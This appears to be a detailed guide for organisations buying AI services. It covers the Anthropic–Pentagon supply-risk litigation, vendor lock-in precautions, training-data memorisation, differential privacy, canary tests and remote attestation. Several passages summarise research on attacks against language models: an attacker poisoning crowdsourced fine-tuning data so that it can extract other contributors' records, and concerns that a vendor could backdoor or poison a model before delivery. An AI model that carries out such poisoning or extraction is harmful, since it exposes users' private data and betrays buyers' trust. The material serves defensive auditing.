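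On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that the majority had accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as a security risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that Hegseth was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology.

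The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different statutes and the appeals court left more of the judgement to Hegseth. Lin wanted some reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage a model. The evidence for that is thin, and on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The narrower point, that a vendor can shape a model before delivery in ways the buyer may not detect, is harder to dismiss. Because this is true of every vendor, it is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, but buyers in general have good reason to want evidence about training.

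Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on different grounds, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. A buyer can reasonably refuse such terms, but that doesn't settle whether it may also exclude the vendor from other companies' contracts.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably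 take the case. Until it does, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 act stands.

The dispute also affected other buyers. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that sells to governments should therefore know which models each of its products contains and how long each model would take to replace.

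### Precautions and what they cost

No single precaution covers all three events.

| Precaution | Order to keep data | Order to stop service | Insolvency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | Leaves little to keep | No help | Leaves little to sell |
| Keys held by the buyer | Partial help | No help | Protects stored data |
| Fixed model version | No help | No help | No help |
| Hosting in the buyer's environment | Logs stay with the buyer | Helps unless the order also binds the buyer | Helps if the licence survives |
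| Weights in escrow | No help | Doubtful | Helps |
| Second vendor | Adds another set of logs | Helps if the order affects only one vendor | Helps |

Zero retention means the vendor discards each letter and answer after processing. The vendor then has no records to check when investigating a complaint, so the buyer has to keep its own logs, which a court can order it to preserve. Features that rely on stored files may not work, and some vendors don't offer zero retention on their most capable models.

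The vendor can also store the buyer's data encrypted, with the buyer holding the key. If the buyer withdraws the key, the stored copies become unreadable. The vendor still needs readable text whenever the model processes a letter, so a court order could reach the data while the key is in use. Managing keys costs little, but a buyer that loses its key loses the data, and withdrawing a key to defeat a known court order could put the buyer in legal trouble.

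A buyer can fix the version by asking for a dated release instead of whatever the vendor currently calls "latest". This protects against unannounced changes, which are a more common problem than bankruptcy. Over an API, though, the buyer has only the vendor's word that the version is fixed, and the arrangement ends when the vendor retires the model. The buyer also goes without later improvements and security fixes.

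A fixed version of a model is much more dependable when the buyer hosts it in its own environment. The Pentagon hosted Claude this way, so Anthropic could not switch it off. Self-hosting is expensive for a small user. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or four with a spare copy. If each processor rents for $3 an hour, four cost about $105,000 a year before staff. The insurer's 1,000 letters a day, at 1,000 tokens each, come to 365 million tokens a year, which an API charging $3 per million would process for about $1,100. A smaller model would narrow the gap, but the insurer would need a strong reason to pay the difference.

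With weight escrow, the vendor deposits a copy of the model with a neutral company, which releases it to the buyer if agreed events occur. The deposit should include the software and settings needed to run the model, and a licence that takes effect on release. The vendor has to update the deposit with every new version. A hash commitment lets the buyer check that the released file is the one deposited, but doesn't show that the deposited model was in service. To check that, the buyer can have the escrow company run a restored copy on a few hundred test letters and compare the answers with those from the live service.

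Tying release from escrow to an event such as ten days without service is safer than tying it to a bankruptcy filing alone, since US courts often refuse to enforce clauses that a filing triggers. Escrow fees are usually modest compared with the cost of hosting, and the greater difficulty is getting the vendor to agree. A small vendor might deposit a whole model, but a leading developer is unlikely to do so for one insurer, and depositing only the adapter would not help. Escrow may also fail if an export-control order binds the escrow company as well as the vendor.

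A second vendor is the most practical protection against an interruption, but the insurer then has to tune and test two models and send its letters to two companies. The second vendor also helps less if both could fail for the same reason. Suppose each has a 4% chance of a long outage in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.16%. If a quarter of each vendor's risk comes from government orders that would stop both, the chance is about 1.1%, nearly seven times higher. Two US vendors that rent machines from the same cloud company share a good deal of risk. A modest open-weight model, already tested and stored on the insurer's own computers, would probably be a better backup than a second leading API, even if it sorted letters less accurately.

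### Is holding the weights enough?

Some people conclude that controlling the weights is the only adequate protection. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding the weights can use a model on its own terms, whatever happens to the vendor's policies or finances. He is mostly right about the events in this section, because a buyer running its own copy sends the vendor no logs that a court could order it to preserve, and the copy keeps working if the vendor goes bankrupt or shuts down its service.

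A buyer can lose the use of a model even when the vendor cannot reach the buyer's copy. Pentagon offices ran Claude on systems that Anthropic could not reach, but their own leadership ordered them to remove it. A private buyer's right to use its copy may also depend on a licence or on export rules.

Having the weights also doesn't let the buyer see how the vendor trained the model. The Pentagon still feared that Anthropic might poison a model before delivery, even though the weights would run on the Pentagon's own systems. Switching to an open-weight model changes whom the buyer has to trust but doesn't remove the problem. Grogan himself notes that most of the leading open reasoning models in early 2026 came from Chinese institutions, which a US defence buyer would be unlikely to find more reassuring. But a buyer that has the weights can at least test them for hidden behaviour in private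 and for as long as it likes.

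## Keeping the buyer's data apart

Most buyers can't host a large model themselves, so they have to send their data to the vendor. Data segregation limits how far the data can spread after that. To train an adapter on the insurer's 20,000 letters, the vendor passes them through several systems, and it may separate its customers' data carefully in some of those systems but not in others.

### Storage, keys and training machines

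Each customer of a tuning service has an account, and access rules determine which accounts and which employees can open that customer's files. Several customers' files are usually stored on the same disks, and only software keeps them apart. If an engineer sets one permission wrongly, another customer could read all 20,000 of the insurer's letters. The insurer can ask for an export of the access rules and a log of everyone who opened its files. If the vendor's terms allow it, the insurer can also open a second account and try to read its files from there.

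Microsoft and AWS both promise to keep a tuned model private to its customer, but the training file needs attention too. If an OpenAI customer doesn't delete that file or set an expiry date, a readable copy of every letter stays in storage.

Encryption adds a second barrier, but if the vendor uses one key for all its customers, anyone who steals that key can decrypt everybody's files. The insurer should therefore ask for its own key. It should also ask for the key service's log, which records each time a program uses the key. If the insurer ran one tuning job on Tuesday and the log has an entry for Saturday night, the insurer should ask the vendor to explain it. The log doesn't show what a program does with the letters after decrypting them, though, and the program could save an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

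The letters must be readable during training. They pass through the training machines' memory and often end up in temporary files. The training program also saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the half-trained weights. If the vendor gives a machine to another customer without wiping it, any of this could leak. The insurer can ask which machines ran its job, whether other customers' jobs shared them, and when the vendor wiped them. Dedicated machines cost more but make those questions easier to answer, and a TEE can prevent even the vendor's administrators from reading the data.

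### Logs, reviewers and derived data

Once the model is in service, its prompt logs fill with new letters every day. A leak of these logs exposes this month's claims, which may be more sensitive than last year's training set. A leak can also happen without an intruder, because vendors' staff read some prompts to look for abuse.

GSA's June draft, as Letson and colleagues describe it, would have required contractors to process government data without human review of the content, and to keep audit logs that track the processing without capturing the data. Such a log does little harm if it leaks, but it makes it hard to work out why the model misread a particular letter. For that reason, a private buyer might accept some human access to its data, as long as it can see the access log.

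Derived data is easy to overlook because it no longer looks like the buyer's letters. Researchers have recovered short texts almost word for word from embeddings, even though these look like meaningless lists of numbers. The vendor may have set aside 2,000 letters to test the tuned model and left them in a testing system with looser access rules. Usage records can reveal a surge in flood claims. The June draft would have stopped contractors from using government data to inform their own marketing, sales or strategy, and it would be sensible for a private buyer to copy that term.

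A vendor might also have the tuned model write artificial letters and treat these as free of customer data. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, tested whether that is safe. They added 3,000 made-up records to the Enron emails, a public collection from a collapsed energy company, and tuned a model with 12 billion weights on the combined data. They then had the tuned model write 100,000 synthetic emails and trained a second model on those alone. The second model still tended to assign higher probability to the 3,000 inserted records than to 3,000 similar ones that they had held back. The signal was clearly weaker than in the tuned model itself, so releasing only synthetic data gives some protection.

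The insurer should ask the vendor for an inventory of every dataset, index and model derived from the insurer's letters, with locations and deletion dates, because a vendor that can't produce one probably can't delete everything.

### Why shared weights are different

A vendor can control which accounts can open a file, but it can't restrict access to the part of a model that came from one insurer's letters. Each training step changes a great many weights slightly, and the next step starts from the changed weights, so after thousands of steps no separate group of weights holds what the model learned from those letters. If the vendor trains its shared base model on the letters, everyone who can query the model can draw on whatever it has retained, even if the letters themselves are still locked in the insurer's account.

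An adapter avoids most of this problem because it is a separate file, so the vendor can restrict who queries it and can delete it. It still needs as much protection as the letters, because training on the letters doesn't anonymise them. If the vendor trains one adapter on several insurers' data, those insurers all share whatever it has memorised.

A shared model that refuses to repeat private text may still have stored it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation (storing text in the weights) from extraction (getting it out). Cooper describes an experiment in which a colleague tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and then extracted passages of New York Times articles it had been trained on earlier. Another customer tuning the same base model could extract the insurer's letters in the same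 way.

### How much tuned models memorise

The usual test gives a model the start of a training text and checks whether the model continues the text word for word. Short matches prove little, because a model can produce a common phrase by chance. Cooper says the field's minimum is 50 tokens, about 37 words. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a much-discussed paper, claims that tuned models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper criticises the paper for counting runs of only five words towards that headline figure, but accepts its longer matches, some of them hundreds of words long.

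Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) applied the 50-token standard in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They tuned models once on a million text sequences, gave them the first 50 tokens of each, and counted how often they reproduced the next 50 exactly. They excluded any text that the base model could already reproduce. A model with 1.4 billion weights memorised 0.015% of sequences from general web pages and 4.6% of those from the Enron emails.

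Borkar and colleagues attribute much of the email figure to duplicated and templated text, such as the disclaimers at the foot of office emails. Larger models memorised more. Their fitted trends suggest that a model with ten times as many weights memorises roughly 2.5 to 7 times as many sequences.

Personal details can leak at much higher rates than whole passages. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports a test of this with phone numbers in Enron emails. It describes training adapters for two small models on 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 target emails containing phone numbers, then prompting the models with the text that came before each number. The models gave the exact number for 33.5% and 44.8% of the emails that had appeared once in training, and for 73.6% and 94.4% of those that had appeared five times.

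These rates are probably near the top of the range. The base models may already have been trained on some of the emails, which have been public since the early 2000s. The attacker also had the real text leading up to the number, which an outsider usually wouldn't have, though someone in a dispute with the insurer could well have it.

Pooling customers' data lets one customer attack another. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tuned models on about 5,000 maths questions and answers from ordinary contributors, plus a few records from an attacker. The attacker's records paired a request, such as "please provide a question about matrices", with a question. This taught the models to respond to such requests with questions like those in their training data. The attacker then asked the trained models for questions on about 400 topics.

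A model with 14 billion weights reproduced 2.38% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word when its training data contained none of the attacker's records, and 8.84% when it contained 50. The attacker needed no special access, only the model's answers, and the best filter the researchers tried missed most of the malicious records. Maths questions follow more predictable patterns than letters do, so these rates may not carry over to an insurer.

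Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, studied a set-up with complete storage separation. Five simulated institutions kept their legal documents to themselves and shared only updates to a common adapter. One then queried the tuned model and obtained up to 56.6% of the personal details that belonged only to another institution.

Much of that figure doesn't come from the tuning. In one comparison, the tuned model output 5,165 details, and the untuned model also output 4,611 (89%) of those. The untuned model produced 308 that the tuned one didn't, so some of the remaining 554 may be due to chance. Two models that had not trained on Chinese legal documents still output 23% and 26% after tuning, but a model can sometimes guess a common name or a birthday. The experiment shows that separate storage doesn't prevent leakage through shared weights, but how much leaks this way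 is uncertain.

A buyer can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates and unnecessary details from its data before sending it. For example, a model doesn't need phone numbers to sort letters into claims and complaints. Borkar and colleagues built a tool that predicts from the base model alone which texts a tuned model will memorise. When they removed the riskiest 10% of a code dataset, memorisation fell from 3.72% to 1.87%, while removing a random 10% made almost no difference. The tool needs the base model's weights, so a buyer could use it with an open-weight model but would need the vendor's help with a closed one.

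### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, give the standard definition. Take a training procedure M that involves some randomness, and two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that D contains one extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible trained models,

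Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. With 20,000 letters, δ should be far below 1 in 20,000, because a procedure that published one letter at random would almost satisfy the definition with δ set to 1 in 20,000.

The definition limits anyone who tries to work out whether a particular letter was in the training data. Whatever method the tester uses, some trained models will lead to the answer "yes" and others to "no". Let S be all the models that lead to "yes". If the letter was in the data, the chance of a "yes" is Pr[M(D) ∈ S], which is the test's true positive rate. If it wasn't, the chance is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

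true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Suppose the tester accepts a 1% false positive rate and δ is negligible. At ε = 1, the tester can identify at most 2.7% of the letters that were in the training data. The limit is 7.4% at ε = 2 and 55% at ε = 4. At ε = 8 the formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. Applying the definition to the "no" answers gives a second limit, but it is 99.97%. A vendor that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε has therefore told the buyer very little.

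The buyer also has to ask what counts as one record. If each letter is a record, the vendor can truthfully report ε = 1, but a policyholder who wrote five letters is only protected at ε = 5. Differential privacy also doesn't hide patterns that run through the whole dataset, such as how the insurer handles flood claims.

In the usual method, the training program calculates how each letter would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds up the changes and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a vendor has a reason to add less than it promised. Ge and colleagues cite a report that one component of Apple's differential privacy system ran with the protection switched off. Their method uses a TEE to check that the vendor added the noise, and it makes this kind of training 4.4% to 14.9% slower.

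Noise can help in practice even when there is too little of it for a meaningful formal guarantee. Mitchell and colleagues trained a small model with that little noise, and most of their inserted records still became much harder to detect. Their most sensitive records still showed a worrying leak, which the older kinds of test record did not reveal. A weak guarantee is better than none, but a buyer shouldn't treat a reassuring test result as a substitute for a small ε.

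### What deletion can show

If the vendor encrypted the buyer's files, it can support its deletion certificate by destroying the key, which makes every backup unreadable at once. The key service's log gives the buyer some evidence that the key was destroyed. Deleting an adapter removes what it learned, unless someone has merged it into another model or trained one on its answers. The certificate should therefore cover the adapter, any merged copies and any synthetic data.

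Removing letters from a shared model is much harder. The dependable way is to retrain the model without them, which for a large base model could cost many times what the insurer is paying. Machine unlearning methods try to avoid retraining. One method stores the changes that each record made to the weights and later subtracts them. This doesn't remove all of the record's influence, because every later training step started from weights that the record had already altered.

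The buyer also can't confirm the removal by examining the model. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, point out that training can produce the same weights with or without a given record, so the weights can't show whether the vendor removed it. They propose a cryptographic proof that the vendor ran an agreed unlearning procedure and that the record is absent from the updated dataset. Their system must also check every later update, or the vendor could put the record back. Even then, a vendor could add the same record again under a new identifier. They built the system only for simple statistical models and small neural networks, and proofs for a large language model would need far more computing.

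An unlearning certificate for a large shared model is therefore mostly a promise. The insurer is better off requiring from the start that the vendor use the insurer's letters only to train a separate adapter.

### Catching forbidden training with canaries

If the contract bans training on the buyer's data, canaries are one of the few ways to catch a breach from outside. The insurer writes 40 pairs of made-up letters, with the letters in each pair differing only in random details, such as a name and a policy number. For each pair, the insurer tosses a coin to decide which letter to include in the data it sends to the vendor, and locks the other away. It should also make a hash commitment to the full list, so that nobody can later accuse it of choosing the pairs to suit the result.

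When the vendor releases a new model, the insurer computes the probability that the model assigns to each letter by multiplying the probabilities of the letter's tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the vendor trained on the canaries, the model should tend to assign a higher probability to the sent letter than to its twin.

If the vendor didn't train on the sent letters, the model can't depend on the coin tosses, and it will favour the sent letter in each pair with probability one half. The chance of 30 or more correct choices out of 40 is then about 0.11%. An insurer that tests 20 successive releases has about a 2% chance of at least one false alarm, so it should repeat a positive test with a second set of pairs before accusing the vendor.

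It is essential to keep similar records out of training for comparison. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a high extraction rate on training data can mislead on its own, and that researchers need to compare it with the rate on similar text the model never saw.

To run the test, the insurer has to submit a text and get back the probability of every token in it, but many vendors' APIs return only the generated answer. The contract can require the vendor to provide these probabilities for a few hundred texts, or to let an auditor run the test. Otherwise, the insurer can only type the beginning of a canary and see whether the model completes the policy number, which works only if the model has strongly memorised the letter. The insurer must also test a model that the vendor wasn't allowed to train on the letters, since the insurer's own adapter was trained on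 them.

Filtering can defeat the test. A vendor that suspects canaries can strip out random strings, and a vendor cleaning data in good faith would have the same effect by replacing names and numbers. Many cleaning programs also remove duplicates, so repeating a canary to strengthen the signal may leave only one copy. Mitchell and colleagues had a language model write their canaries as unusual but plausible office emails, which should be harder to filter out than strings of random words but may not survive rewriting. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) describes how a trainer can have another model rephrase a dataset before training on it, which undermines detectors that look for the original wording. The paper proposes searching for instructions that would produce similar rewrites and testing those rewrites, but this takes more work and depends on guessing well what the vendor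 did.

### Why a negative result proves little

OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Unmasking the Secret Code* how much a canary test depends on details that a buyer can't see. They tuned a model with 20 billion weights on about 10,000 banking queries, some containing made-up four-digit codes. They then ranked the correct code among all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave each one.

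In one version, the customer's message did not show the code, but the answer the model had to learn included it. After 16 appearances in training, the correct code typically ranked first. In another version, the code was visible in the message, so the model could copy it into the answer. After 64 appearances, the correct code still typically ranked below 4,000th, hardly better than chance, even though the model had repeatedly produced it during training.

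A canary is more likely to work if the vendor adds the insurer's letters to the training text of its next base model than if it uses them in a normal tuning job for sorting letters. A base model is usually trained to predict every token, including the policy number. In the tuning job, the letter is the input and the category is the answer, so the model may never be trained to produce the number.

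How easily a code can be detected also depends on when it appears in training. When each code appeared eight times and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) stayed constant, codes that appeared early typically ranked around 780th and codes that appeared late ranked first. When the learning rate fell during training, the pattern reversed, and late codes ranked only around 4,000th. Adding other canaries to the data also made existing ones easier to detect. The buyer usually doesn't know when its codes appeared in the vendor's training run, how the learning rate changed, or whether the data contained other canaries.

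Forty pairs are also too few to catch a faint signal. If training makes the model choose correctly 60% of the time, the insurer can expect about 24 correct choices, and the count will reach 30 only about 3.5% of the time. With 400 pairs and a threshold of 231, which has a similar false alarm rate, the insurer would catch the same vendor about 83% of the time. But more pairs mean more fake letters in the training data, and 400 would be 2% of the insurer's total.

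### Testing ordinary letters

A buyer that didn't plant canaries can try membership inference, which tests whether particular real records were in the training data. Researchers often report the test's performance as an AUC, the chance that it scores a random training record above a random record that wasn't used in training. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The results for large models are mostly poor. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) compares earlier studies and lists an AUC below 0.7 for a study of unusually strong attacks and about 0.5 for a study of ordinary ones. Baidoo and Diboo also warn that some high scores come from differences in, for example, date or topic between the two sets of text, which a test can pick up even if the model has memorised nothing.

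Testing whether a record was used in training is easier with a fine-tuned model, because the tester can compare it with the base model. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) made this comparison on nine models with adapters, and *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports an AUC of about 0.77 for the method. That still leaves a lot of doubt about whether any single record was used. In one set of results from *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the best method identified 5.3% of training records at a 1% false positive rate, while older methods identified 0.8% to 2.7%.

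A test that is weak on a single letter can still be useful on many at once. The insurer could pick 1,000 letters at random to keep from the vendor, send the rest, and later test those 1,000 alongside 1,000 that it sent. At the rates in the window-based study, it would expect to flag about 10 of the letters it kept and 53 of those it sent, a gap far too large to be chance. The choice must be random because if the insurer kept back only its newest letters, a difference in subject matter could produce the same gap. The method works much better on a model tuned on a few thousand letters than on a base model that read them once among trillions of other tokens, though the insurer would most like to detect the second kind of breach.

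## Using remote attestation to check what is running

Remote attestation lets the insurer check the vendor's software before sending any letters, whereas canaries and membership tests can detect misuse only after the vendor has the data. It relies on a TEE, which in today's cloud servers usually protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others). Without a TEE, whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that runs a server's virtual machines, can read everything inside them. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

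### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a cloud company runs the vendor's model in a TEE. The insurer has uploaded its letters encrypted and keeps the key in its own key service.

1. The vendor publishes hashes of the approved software, including the operating system and the program that runs the model. These hashes are the reference values.
2. The cloud company starts the virtual machine. The processor hashes the software as it loads, and the result is the measurement.
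3. The insurer's key service sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor puts the measurement and the nonce into a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. If the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the GPU produces a signed report too.
5. A verifier checks the reports. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks: the signature must trace back to the chip maker, the measurement must match a reference value, and the nonce must be fresh.
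6. If the reports pass, the key service sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, where the letters become readable.

If an administrator at the cloud company had altered one line of the program, the measurement would not match and the insurer would withhold its key. The nonce prevents anyone from passing off last month's report as today's.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, named the roles in this procedure in RFC 9334, a 2023 document.

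| Role in RFC 9334 | Who fills it here | What the insurer trusts it for |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The TEE on the cloud company's server | Correct measurements and a signing key that nobody has stolen |
| Endorser | The chip makers | Sound chip designs, and certificates for genuine chips only |
| Reference value provider | The vendor | Hashes of software that does what the vendor claims |
| Verifier | The insurer, the cloud company or a specialist service | Carrying out every check |
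| Relying party | The insurer's key service | Releasing the key only after a pass |

The insurer can act as its own verifier, but it can't replace the chip makers. It also depends on the cloud company for availability. Nvidia points out in its guidance that whoever operates the machines can still cut the power or refuse to start the virtual machine.

A vendor can use the same procedure to protect its weights by shipping the model encrypted and releasing the key only to a TEE running approved software. A closed model could then run in the insurer's own data centre without the insurer being able to read the weights. That would keep the letters in-house, but the vendor could withhold the key the next time the machine restarts, so the insurer's access to the model would be less secure than that of a buyer with its own copy of the weights.

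### What a valid report shows

A valid attestation report shows that approved software was loaded on genuine hardware. If the measurement covers the weights, the report also shows that the model answering today is the one someone checked. The report can help show that the vendor used the data as agreed, if someone has read the software's code and confirmed that it doesn't copy the letters anywhere.

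An attestation report is not evidence that the model is accurate, unbiased, honestly trained or free of backdoors. Bicakci writes that when AI helps to score grant applications, attestation can show which model and scoring rules processed an application, but not whether the score was fair. Nvidia's guidance says that its design doesn't protect against a malicious software image from the model's maker, or against an application that logs its users' data. In both cases the software has the approved hash, so the report is still valid.

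The processor also measures only part of what a system uses. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the problems this can cause in a system Meta built to summarise WhatsApp messages inside TEEs, so that Meta itself can't read them. Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

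The system loaded some settings after the processor had taken its measurement, so a malicious insider could have used those settings to run other code and the report would still have passed. The system also relied on the patch level reported by the firmware instead of checking AMD's signed certificate. Because the reports contained nothing unique to each connection, an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have reused its report indefinitely.

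Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partially before launch. It left eight less serious ones unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits thinks other TEE systems probably have similar flaws, so a buyer should ask for an audit of the whole system as well as the signed report.

Even a fresh report may not protect the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker could silently divert a connection to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate one. The attack works because the report identifies the software but not the particular server the client is talking to. The research examined seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected products included Meta's system and Edgeless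 Systems' Contrast.

### Why open code and reproducible builds matter

When the hashes match, the insurer knows that the vendor is running the software it said it would run. If that software copies every letter to another server, the hashes will still match, so someone has to read the source code and confirm that the approved file was built from it.

Confirming that the measurement in the report matches the published code is hard because compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files. A compiler turns source code into a file that a processor can run, and it may also record the time, for example. Any difference in the file changes the hash. With a reproducible build, the developer removes these differences so that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file. The insurer or an outside researcher can then compile the published code and compare the file's hash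 with the measurement. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards reproducible builds but that full reproducibility remained difficult.

Vendors that won't publish their code can let an auditor read it, compile it and sign the resulting hash. The insurer then has to trust the auditor, which is still better than relying on the vendor alone. A public ledger of approved hashes also helps, because a vendor that must list each version before using it can't secretly make a special one for a single customer.

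Open code has limits with AI because much of the system's behaviour comes from the weights. If a model sorts letters, for example, the code shows where the letters go but not how the model will sort them.

### TEEs on graphics processors

Large models run on GPUs, and Nvidia brought GPU TEEs to market with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the newer Blackwell generation works. The hardware encrypts the link between the main processor and the GPU, and any links between GPUs. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation passes. Prompts, answers and weights stay protected throughout.

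A single H100 with 94 gigabytes of memory can't hold the 140-gigabyte model from the self-hosting example. The vendor can either spread the model across several GPUs or compress the weights from two bytes each to one, which may change the model's answers a little.

Attestation covers less of the system when a customer uses several GPUs. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Hopper's multi-GPU mode gave one customer all of a machine's GPUs. On Blackwell's B300, the cloud company can split the GPUs into protected groups of one, two, four or eight, but customers share the switches that connect them. A customer can verify the GPUs and see whether the connections are healthy, but the signed evidence doesn't yet cover the program that manages the switches or the routes it sets.

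When a model is spread over many servers, each server has to provide an attestation, and the servers have to check one another before exchanging data. Commercial systems already do this when a model answers questions. Methods for proving that a large training run took place across many machines are less developed, so attestation is harder for a buyer to get for training.

The slowdown depends on the work. *The Serialized Bridge* summarises earlier tests on Hopper in which jobs that mostly compute ran at close to normal speed, while jobs that move a lot of data on and off the GPU slowed down. Sorting short letters with a model that stays in GPU memory should mostly be compute, so the slowdown should be small.

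### Services that offer attestation

In late 2026 the best-known AI services with attestation are for consumers. Meta's guide to its WhatsApp system, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026), covers how the client verifies a server. In June 2026, Apple extended its Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from its devices, to Google's cloud, using Intel TDX and Blackwell GPUs. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) states that Apple and Google made the software on the host machines open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

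The insurer can't send its letters through either of these, but it has other options. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a TEE and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. Azure and Google Cloud also rent machines with TEE-capable GPUs, on which the insurer could run an open-weight model and do the attestation itself. Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference. A buyer using an ordinary API should assume it will get no signed report unless the contract requires one.

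### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute shows how much attestation depends on who does the checking. When a request is too demanding for a user's phone, the system sends it to Google's servers. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that the user's data is then unavailable to anyone else, "including Google". The ordinary servers use AMD's TEE, and the model runs on Google's own AI chips, on a platform that Google describes as comparable to a typical TEE.

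Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found a timing weakness that might let an attacker identify users under particular conditions, but rated it hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users hides the signal. The review did not cover AMD's TEE platform or the phone apps.

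The consultants' most important conclusion was that phones rely on Google to have checked the servers. A central Google system checks each server's report against Google's internal reference values and then authorises the server. A phone trusts a server that can use the right key. In the terms of RFC 9334, Google is the verifier and the reference value provider, and for its AI chips it is also the endorser.

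Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design protects users well from a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data. They considered this unavoidable, since practical AI has to process readable data and the hardware's maker could always add a way to extract it. They knew of no commercially reasonable precaution that Google had left out.

When the system launched in November 2025, Google published hashes of its server software in a ledger and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. Trail of Bits lists a further audit of the system's server-side memory, dated September 2026. A business buyer should ask for outside inspection from the start and preferably verify the evidence itself.

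### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation also fails if an attacker can break the chip's security, and researchers have done this several times since 2025. Four of the attacks below use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a processor and its memory.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Products affected | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with older DDR4 memory | Intel: out of scope |
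| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Intel and AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Brief physical access, plus control of the server's software | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Researchers told Intel and AMD in advance |
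| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, plus a device such as a GPU | Not given | AMD SEV-SNP | Firmware fixes |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Not given | AMD SEV-SNP | Processor and firmware fixes |

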